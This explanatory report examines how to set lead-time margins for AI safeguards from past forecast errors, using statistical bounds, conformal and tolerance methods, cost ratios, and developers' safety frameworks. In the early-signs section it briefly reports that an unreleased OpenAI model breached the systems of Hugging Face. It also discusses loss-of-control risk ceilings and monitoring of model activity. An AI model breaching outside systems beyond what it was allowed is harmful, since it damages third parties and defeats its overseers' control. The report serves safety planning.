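Past errors alone can support a margin that the next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding only if there are at least 19 of them. For a 1% chance, there must be at least 99. The past errors must also be interchangeable with the error on the next forecast, but AI errors that share a few causes probably are not. A planner with fewer errors has to assume something else, such as a known standard deviation, a normal distribution, or a resemblance between AI and other technologies.

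### Bounds from the mean and standard deviation

In 1928 Francesco Cantelli published a limit on how much of a distribution can lie far above its mean. If earliness has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(E ≥ μ + vσ) ≤ 1/(1 + v²)

for any shape of distribution and any positive v. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. Let Z be the error's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so that Z averages 0 and Z² averages 1. The square of (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z is v or more. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability that Z reaches v. That average is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)², which simplifies to 1/(1 + v²).

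To get a margin, we set the limit equal to the accepted risk α and solve for v:

v = √((1 − α)/α)

This gives 4.36 standard deviations for a 5% risk and 9.95 for a 1% risk. The margin is shorter if the distribution has a single peak, meaning that errors become steadily rarer on both sides of the most common value. A one-sided form of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality then limits the risk to 4/(9(1 + v²)) when v is above about 1.3, so

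v = √(4/(9α) − 1)

or 2.81 standard deviations for 5% and 6.59 for 1%. The table applies these bounds, and two more from Ion and colleagues, to the running example, where σ is 1.5 years and the mean error is zero.

| Assumption about the errors | Limit on the risk | 5% margin | 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/(1 + v²) | 4.36σ, 6.5 years | 9.95σ, 14.9 years |
| Symmetrical | 1/(2v²) | 3.16σ, 4.7 years | 7.07σ, 10.6 years |
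| Single peak | 4/(9(1 + v²)) | 2.81σ, 4.2 years | 6.59σ, 9.9 years |
| Single peak and symmetrical | 2/(9v²) | 2.11σ, 3.2 years | 4.71σ, 7.1 years |
| Normal | – | 1.64σ, 2.5 years | 2.33σ, 3.5 years |

The distribution of AI forecast errors may have more than one peak. It has two in the earlier example, where a new training method might speed up progress, so only Cantelli's bound applies there.

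These margins are long because they have to cover the worst distribution with the given standard deviation. For Cantelli's 5% margin, the worst distribution has 95% of capabilities arriving exactly 0.23σ late and the other 5% exactly 4.36σ early. Real forecast errors are unlikely to look like this. With the exponential early tail from the earlier comparison, the same margin would fail 0.5% of the time, and with normal errors about once in 150,000 forecasts.

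If a capability is forecast to arrive in five years, it can't arrive 6.5 years early, but that limit doesn't help much. In the worst case, early arrivals can come anywhere up to five years ahead of the forecast, so a margin just short of five years could still fail 8.3% of the time. A planner who knows only the mean and standard deviation would need the safeguard in place today to guarantee a risk of at most 5%.

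### When the standard deviation is an estimate

The bounds hold only for the true mean and standard deviation, so they can be too low when the planner estimates σ from a small sample.

Nuclear engineers sometimes have to estimate the tail from contamination measurements at only about ten points. In *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) tested several formulas on simulated data in which 5% of values exceed the threshold. With the true mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's bound on that risk was 23% to 27%, and a slightly looser version of the single-peak bound was 12% to 14%. The normal formula gave 3% to 5%.

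They then estimated the mean and standard deviation from small samples of a moderately skewed distribution. The table shows how often each method underestimated the true risk of 5%.

| Method | 10 values | 30 values |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 68% | 71% |
| Single-peak bound | 16% | 3% |
| Cantelli's bound | 2% | 0% |

The single-peak bound is never too low when the true σ is known, but when σ was estimated from ten values, the bound was too low in about one sample in six. Blatman and colleagues reduced this to 7% by drawing many new samples from the original ten values, with repeats allowed, and using one of the highest resulting estimates of risk. This accounts for chance variation in the estimate of σ, but resampling can't supply large errors that the original sample doesn't contain.

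Another version of the bound uses the sample's own mean and standard deviation. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, quote a result from 1984 for the chance that the next value lies at least λ sample standard deviations from the sample mean, on either side. With n past values, that chance is at most

⌊(n + 1)(n² − 1 + nλ²)/(n²λ²)⌋ / (n + 1)

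where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. The rounded number never falls below 1, so the limit never falls below 1/(n + 1). With 20 errors, a margin of 4.7 sample standard deviations brings the limit down to 1/21, or 4.8%, and no longer margin brings it any lower.

### Margins from ranks

We can get 1/(n + 1) more simply by ranking the errors. Suppose a planner has n past errors and the next forecast will add one more. Assume that every order of the n + 1 errors is equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability. Then each error has the same chance of being the largest, so the next error exceeds all the past ones with probability 1/(n + 1).

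A planner can thus use the largest past error as the margin. With 19 past errors, the chance that this margin is too short is 1/20, or 5%, and with 99 it is 1%. This holds for any continuous distribution, even one with an infinite standard deviation. Using the second-largest of n past errors gives a shorter margin but raises the risk to 2/(n + 1), so a planner would need 39 past errors to keep the risk at 5%.

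Conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to the errors of any forecasting method. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, describe the general rule, which sets the margin at the past error with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 40 errors, the 5% margin is the 39th smallest, which is the second largest. The 1% margin would be the 41st smallest of 40 errors. No such error exists, so by convention the margin is infinite.

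The 5% is also an average over all the samples the planner might have drawn. Pasche and colleagues give the distribution of the true risk around that average. If the planner uses the largest of 19 errors, the true risk is above 5% in 38% of samples and above 14.6% in one in twenty.

Wilks's rule, from 1941, gives a stronger guarantee. The chance that all n errors fall below the true (1 − α) quantile is (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the largest error is at least as long as the required margin, the planner needs

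1 − (1 − α)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest n that satisfies this is 59 for a 5% risk and 299 for a 1% risk.

| Number of past errors | Chance that the next error exceeds them all | Confidence that the largest covers the 5% margin | Confidence that it covers the 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 40% | 10% |
| 19 | 5% | 62% | 17% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 95% | 45% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 63% |
| 299 | 0.3% | Almost 100% | 95% |

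Engineers have used Wilks's rule in nuclear safety since the early 1990s, often with 59 runs of a computer model of a reactor. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that a new set of runs can give a considerably different maximum, so two analysts can reach different safety limits for the same reactor. Two planners with different sets of 59 forecasts would have the same problem.

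The rule can also make margins longer than necessary because, according to *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), the margin has to be one of the observed errors. A planner needs at least 93 errors before the second largest gives 95% confidence that a new error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. With 80 errors, the planner still has to use the largest, which gives 98% confidence.

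Pasche and colleagues go beyond the largest error by fitting a generalized Pareto curve to the tail and using the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the guarantee then holds only for very large samples and under further assumptions. A planner with a few dozen AI forecasts would again depend on a poorly known shape parameter.

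### When past and future errors are not interchangeable

Errors with a shared cause make a rank-based margin look safer than it is. Suppose twenty errors come from four model releases, with five nearly equal errors from each. Treating all the errors as interchangeable gives the next one a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of exceeding them all. But if the next capability arrives with a new release, only the releases are interchangeable, and the chance is 1 in 5 (20%).

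*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends conformal prediction to grouped data, such as forecast errors grouped by model release. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes between predicting a case from a new group and predicting another case from a known one. A planner preparing for future models usually faces a new group, so a margin with at most a 5% chance of being exceeded needs errors from at least 19 separate releases.

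A change in the speed of progress also breaks the assumption. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, simulated 2,000 observations whose pattern changed abruptly twice. Prediction intervals designed to contain 90% of new values contained only 83.5%, and coverage fell most just after each change. When the pattern drifted gradually, the intervals contained 83.8%.

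Giving each observation 1% less weight than the next newer one raised these figures to between 88% and 89%. However, weighting reduces the amount of usable data. If each error gets ρ times the weight of the next newer one, the lowest risk the method can support is 1 − ρ, however long the record, so a planner who uses ρ = 0.9 can never get below a 10% risk.

Barber and colleagues also point out that their limit on the loss adds to the accepted risk instead of multiplying it, which can matter a great deal when that risk is very small. For example, a loss of six percentage points raises a 10% risk to 16% and a 1% risk to 7%.

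Another test involved predicting how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in each US county. It used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to set 90% intervals for the other 1,957, as a forecaster might on election night if eastern counties reported first. The intervals contained only 74% of the results. A recent record of when AI capabilities arrived can also be unrepresentative, with too many early arrivals, which would probably make the margin too long. But a margin based on coding tests could be too short or too long for another kind of capability.

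### Corrections for few errors under a normal distribution

If errors are normal, even the ordinary ones give information about the tail, so a planner can set a 5% margin with fewer than 19. The planner still has to allow for errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation. Let m be the average of n past errors and s their standard deviation. The difference between the next error and m has a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), because m is itself uncertain. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland (2005) use the fact that this difference, divided by s√(1 + 1/n), follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The margin is therefore

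M = m + t s √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the (1 − α) quantile of that distribution. With ten errors and a 5% risk, t is 1.833, so the margin is 1.92 sample standard deviations above the average error. If s is 1.5 years and the average error is zero, this comes to 2.9 years, compared with 2.5 from the uncorrected formula.

This prediction margin fails 5% of the time on average over many samples, as does a margin set by the largest of 19 errors. A planner who wants 95% confidence that the margin will fail no more than 5% of the time, as in Wilks's rule, needs a tolerance margin. With ten errors, this is 2.91 sample standard deviations, or 4.4 years. The multiplier comes from the noncentral t distribution, an asymmetric version of the Student t. The table gives both multipliers for several sample sizes.

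| Independent errors | Prediction, 5% risk | Tolerance, 5% risk | Prediction, 1% risk | Tolerance, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 5.74 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.91 | 2.96 | 3.98 |
| 30 | 1.73 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 3.06 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

If ten AI forecast errors carry only as much information as five independent ones, the multipliers in the first row are a better guide. In the running example, the tolerance margin for a 5% risk would then be 6.3 years, longer than the forecast horizon.

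The corrections account for a small sample but not for a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape. According to course notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, a larger sample does not make a normal prediction interval valid for data that aren't normal. When Blatman and colleagues applied the tolerance method to their skewed distribution, it underestimated the risk in 17% of samples of ten values and 25% of samples of thirty. The larger samples did worse because the correction shrinks as data accumulate, while the error from assuming the wrong shape does not.

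### Borrowing errors from other technologies

A planner with few past errors from AI forecasts can also use errors from forecasts of other technologies. Treating all the errors as one sample would assume that AI forecasts have the same bias as the rest, while using only the AI errors would discard whatever the technologies have in common. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives the AI errors more weight when there are more of them, or when the technologies differ more from one another. It relies on random-effects models, which, as *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains, describe variation within and between groups.

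For bias, the pooled estimate is

w × (average AI error) + (1 − w) × (average error for other technologies)

where the weight on the AI errors is

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of independent AI errors, σ is their standard deviation, and τ is the standard deviation of the true biases across technologies. The formula assumes that the average for the other technologies is well known.

Suppose ten AI capabilities arrived 0.9 years earlier than forecast on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, while forecasts of other technologies were unbiased. If τ is half a year, then τ² is 0.25 and σ²/n is 0.225, so w is 0.53 and the pooled bias is 0.47 years. The next table shows the result for other values of τ, with 5% margins that assume normal errors and allow for uncertainty in the bias.

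| Variation in bias between technologies (τ) | Weight on the AI errors | Pooled early bias | 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.2 years | 15% | 2 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.5 years | 53% | 6 months | 3.0 years |
| 1 year | 82% | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 11 months | 3.5 years |

If AI capabilities really arrive 0.9 years earlier than forecast on average, a planner who sets τ at 0.2 years gets a margin that is too short about one time in eight. If the ten early arrivals were luck and the true bias is zero, a planner who ignores the other technologies prepares about a year too soon.

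The planner can estimate τ from the differences among the other technologies. The main objection to pooling is that this estimate assumes AI differs from them no more than they differ from one another. Farmer and Lafond's cost data could supply dozens of technologies, but their forecasts extrapolated costs with a formula, whereas many AI forecasts are human judgements. Technology costs also tend to change less abruptly than AI capabilities.

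Participants in the Persuasion Tournament erred in opposite directions on AI and clean energy. This suggests that τ is large and that errors on other technologies should have little influence on the estimated bias for AI.

Pooling the spread of AI errors with that of other technologies carries a similar risk. Suppose ten AI errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and errors for other technologies suggest a standard deviation of one year. If the planner gives the other technologies two thirds as much weight as the AI errors, the pooled standard deviation is 1.3 years and the 5% margin falls from 2.9 to 2.4 years. If the true standard deviation for AI is two years, the 2.4-year margin is too short 11% of the time, compared with about 7% for the 2.9-year margin.

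Planners could instead pool errors from forecasts of different kinds of AI capability, such as coding, games and laboratory work. These forecasts resemble the next AI forecast more closely than forecasts of technology costs do, but each kind of capability has only a few scored dates.

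## How should a margin be chosen when the tail is uncertain?

Planners should start by comparing the harm of having a safeguard late with the harm of having it early. If a month without it is 19 times as bad as a month of having it ready too soon, they should accept a 5% risk of being late, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad. There are too few past errors to tell exactly how long a margin either risk requires. But a margin that is too short usually does more harm than one that is too long by the same amount, so uncertainty about the tail is a reason to start earlier.

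### From costs to an accepted risk

Suppose each month in which the safeguard is ready but not yet needed costs one unit, and each month in which the capability exists without the safeguard costs r units. Now suppose the planner makes the margin one month longer. If the safeguard would have been ready in time anyway, the extra month costs one unit. If it would have been late, the extra month saves r units. A longer margin is therefore worthwhile as long as

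r × P(E > M) > P(E ≤ M)

The best margin is the one at which the two sides are equal:

P(E ≤ M) = r/(1 + r)

This margin is the r/(1 + r) quantile of earliness, so the probability of a shortfall is 1/(1 + r). Retailers use the same rule to decide how many newspapers to order, since they can't sell today's paper tomorrow. In experiments, people tend to order too close to average demand. A safeguard planner with the same habit would choose too short a margin.

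The table applies the rule to the running example, a five-year forecast with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

| Cost ratio r | Accepted risk | Margin with normal errors | Margin with a long early tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 9 | 10% | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 19 | 5% | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 99 | 1% | 3.5 years | 5.4 years |

The planner needs only a rough value of r. Doubling it from 19 to 38 adds five months to the margin if errors are normally distributed and a year if they have the long early tail.

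A government might use the biosecurity survey described earlier to estimate r. Experts thought that AI matching top virologists would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. That is at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year, or 100 a month. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a tenth of these deaths, the government values each life at $10 million, and keeping the safeguard ready costs $5 million a month. A month without the safeguard then costs $100 million, so r is 20.

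The rule assumes that harm is proportional to the time without protection, which is often wrong. Once thieves have copied a model, better security a month later does not get it back. If every failure immediately did as much harm as a year without protection, in addition to the harm from each unprotected month, the best margin for r = 19 and normal errors would rise from 2.5 to 3.1 years, and the accepted risk would fall from 5% to 2%. The margin should also be longer if each unprotected month is more dangerous than the last, for example because models keep improving.

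Even with proportional losses, making the margin too long is not as harmful as making it too short by the same amount when r = 19 and errors are normal. A margin one year too long adds the same average loss as having the safeguard too soon by six extra months, while a margin one year too short adds as much as having it too soon by twelve extra months.

### How late is the safeguard when the margin fails?

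Two tails can require almost the same margin and still lead to very different failures. If a generalized Pareto curve with scale β and shape ξ describes errors above a threshold u, the average delay after a margin M has failed is

(β + ξ(M − u))/(1 − ξ)

The next table uses the earlier example of forty errors from ten-year forecasts, eight of them above two years, with β at one year.

| ξ | 5% margin | Average delay when it fails | 1% margin | Average delay when it fails |
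|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.2 years | 0.6 years | 4.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 0 | 3.4 years | 1.0 years | 5.0 years | 1.0 years |
| 0.3 | 3.7 years | 2.2 years | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |

When the 5% margins fail, people go without protection more than three times as long under the heaviest tail as under the lightest. The 2.2-year figure includes some impossible arrivals, dated before the forecast. Treating those as arrivals on the day of the forecast reduces the figure to 1.8 years.

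A planner who cares about how long failures last can instead limit the average time without protection. If ξ = 0, the 5% margin leaves an average of 18 days without protection across all forecasts. Staying within 18 days would require a margin of 2.9 years if ξ = −0.2 and 5.7 years if ξ = 0.3. The shape of the tail therefore also matters at a 5% risk, although the 5% margins in the table hardly differ.

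### The rules side by side

The next table compares the rules from earlier sections on the running example. For the extreme-value fit, it assumes that eight of forty errors exceed 1.3 years, by ten months on average, as is typical of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. For the rules that use the largest past error, it shows the typical margin if errors are normal.

| Rule | What the planner relies on | 5% margin, years | 1% margin, years |
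|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tails on both sides | Student t, three degrees of freedom | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Extreme-value fit | Forty errors, ξ between −0.2 and 0.3 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| Normal formula | Known standard deviation | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Largest past error | 19 errors for 5%, 99 for 1% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Prediction margin | Ten normal errors | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Long early tail | Exponential errors | 3.0 | 5.4 |
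| Normal formula with bias correction | Known early bias of nine months | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Single-peak symmetrical bound | Known standard deviation | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Largest past error, 95% confidence | 59 errors for 5%, 299 for 1% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Single-peak bound | Known mean and standard deviation | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Tolerance margin, 95% confidence | Ten normal errors | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Symmetrical bound | Known standard deviation | 4.7 | 10.6 |
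| Cantelli's bound | Known mean and standard deviation | 6.5 | 14.9 |

A planner who is unsure of the distribution's shape should average the shortfall probabilities under each possible shape, rather than the margins. If the normal curve and the long early tail seem equally likely, a margin of 2.7 years gives an average shortfall probability of 5%, and a margin of 4.5 years gives 1%. More than nine tenths of that 1% comes from the long early tail, so when the acceptable risk is small, even a moderate chance of such a tail largely determines the margin.

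### Margins longer than the horizon

Cantelli's 5% margin is 6.5 years, which is longer than the five-year forecast. Any margin of five years or more means the safeguard should already be in place, so it makes no difference whether the margin is 6.5 or 14.9 years.

If the safeguard takes two years to build, a three-year margin means starting today. For a 1% risk, all the margins in the table are longer than three years, so the planner should start now whichever rule is right. For a 5% risk, the shortest margin would let the planner wait a year, and the normal formula would allow six months.

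The more useful question is then how much risk remains if work starts today. The safeguard would be ready in two years, three years before the forecast date. It would come too late 2.3% of the time with normal errors, 2% with heavy tails on both sides, 5% with the long early tail, and 6.7% with normal errors and an early bias of nine months. If that risk is too high, a longer margin can't help. The planner has to build something simpler that is ready sooner, or find a way to delay the capability.

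### Correct the forecast or widen the margin?

If forecasts tend to be too late, a planner can move the forecast date earlier or keep the date and use a larger standard deviation. Moving the date works better when the bias is known. If forecasts are nine months too late on average, multiplying the standard deviation by 1.3 gives the right 5% margin, but it makes the 10% margin two months too short and the 1% margin four months too long.

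Measuring the spread of past errors around zero instead of around their average also corrects only part of the bias. In the running example, it raises the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.7 years, but a margin meant to fail 5% of the time still fails 9% of the time.

The main objection to moving the date is that forecasters may already have adapted. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts for 2025 had a median error of three weeks, so adding nine months to forecasts like theirs would correct for a bias that had almost disappeared.

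However, an unnecessary correction does less harm than ignoring a real bias. For r = 19, correcting for a nine-month bias that no longer exists does as much harm as having the safeguard too soon for an extra 3.5 months, compared with an extra six months for ignoring a bias that persists. The full correction is therefore better than none if the chance that the bias persists is above about 37%. If the chance is 50%, the best margin is 2.9 years, which includes a little over half of the nine-month correction.

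### Margins in developers' frameworks

The large AI developers mostly link safeguards to tests of existing models, not to forecast dates. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no lead-time margin. An earlier version required a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) between the models Anthropic tested and a dangerous threshold.

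The current policy uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an illustration of normal progress. At that pace, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months.

Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing models was too immature to show how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it had relied on rough predictions in one domain because its tests there were not designed to establish the buffer. The company thought the risk was minimal at the time but warned that it might need numerical predictions later. These explanations concern the limits of testing, not a record of past forecast errors.

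OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets measurable thresholds, and OpenAI promises not to deploy models above them until it has built sufficient safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a safety review before each stage of development and says it holds back models when it needs more time.

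Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* comes closer to planning by date. It proposes scheduling the preparation of safeguards around forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold, but its summary gives no figure for how far ahead of that date they should be ready. It also assumes that capabilities grow without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, although this growth could be very fast in calendar time. A forecast could therefore correctly estimate the computing power needed to reach a threshold but still get the date wrong.

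### Watching for early signs

A planner can also wait for a sign, such as a model passing an easier test, before starting work. This replaces a long forecast with a shorter one, which usually has a smaller error in years. In the running example, the standard deviation is 30% of the forecast horizon. If that percentage also holds for shorter forecasts, a 5% margin based on a normal distribution takes up about half of any horizon and leaves the rest for building. A safeguard that takes two years to build would then need a sign almost four years before the expected arrival.

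Real warnings can be much shorter. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. Those 25 days are enough time to tighten access to a model, but not to put in place a safeguard that takes months. The warning sign can also be the harm itself. Axios reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

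OpenAI gained time by slowing down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other tasks remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

A developer that can always pause needs no margin for its own models, because it can hold back a capability until the safeguard is ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy promised to do this. The current policy promises to delay highly capable models mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

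Whether to rely on early signs or a forecast date therefore depends on how long a safeguard takes to set up. A developer can wait for an early sign before adding a filter that takes two weeks, but a government that needs two years to set up DNA screening has to rely on a forecast date. For automated research, Anthropic suggests an intermediate option, in which earlier or easier thresholds would trigger less demanding safeguards.

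### Buying time with a delay

Holding back the capability for one year has the same effect as lengthening the margin by a year. In the running example, that reduces a 5% risk to 1% if errors are normally distributed. The delay works only if the developer recognises the capability in time and no rival reaches it first.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how much protection such a delay can provide. Lead-time margins assume that the dates when capabilities will arrive are uncertain. Gan's model instead treats the arrival dates under full-speed development as known, and the pace at which safety research produces protection as uncertain.

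A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to let no capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan takes the main figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

Without protection, the final model's risk in this scenario would be 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the risk log₂(57), or about 5.8, times. If all computing power goes to safety research and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, this takes about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 in total. But if safety research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, and no policy can both stay under the risk ceiling and meet the deadline.

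The extra 17 months are more than half the length of the 5% margin in the running example. Uncertainty about building time can thus matter almost as much as uncertainty about the arrival date, but a margin based only on forecast errors doesn't account for it.

One policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path 12 months late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

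If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed value, the cheapest policy of this type needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start and costs 4.1%. The guaranteed margins in the table also shrink when a planner can rule out some error distributions. A guarantee has to cover the worst case still possible, so evidence that rules out bad cases is valuable even if it doesn't change the best estimate.

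The model assumes the lab follows the rule, and it leaves out the rival's decisions. The 75% risk is also far above the medians of 5% to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. He finds that the required productivity stays the same if the risk and the ceiling fall in proportion.

### The cost of being ready too soon

Safeguards can be expensive to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. But most of that expense arises only while the monitoring is running. A developer can build and test the system early and switch it on when a model becomes dangerous, so having it ready too soon can cost much less than running it.

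Early safeguards may also be obsolete by the time the capability arrives. Gan tests this by varying the start date of a 12-month pause for safety research. In the basic scenario, pausing at the start is best and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half of what researchers learn stops being useful as models improve, the best start date moves to month two, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. If safety research also becomes three times as productive by the end, the best start date is month nine, which leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%.

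In this model, obsolescence alone is therefore a weak reason to wait. It could matter more for a narrow safeguard, such as a filter designed for one AI model, which may be useless for the next. If obsolescence doubles the cost of each month of being ready too soon, the cost ratio r falls from 19 to 9.5, and the margin for normally distributed errors falls from 2.5 to 2.0 years.
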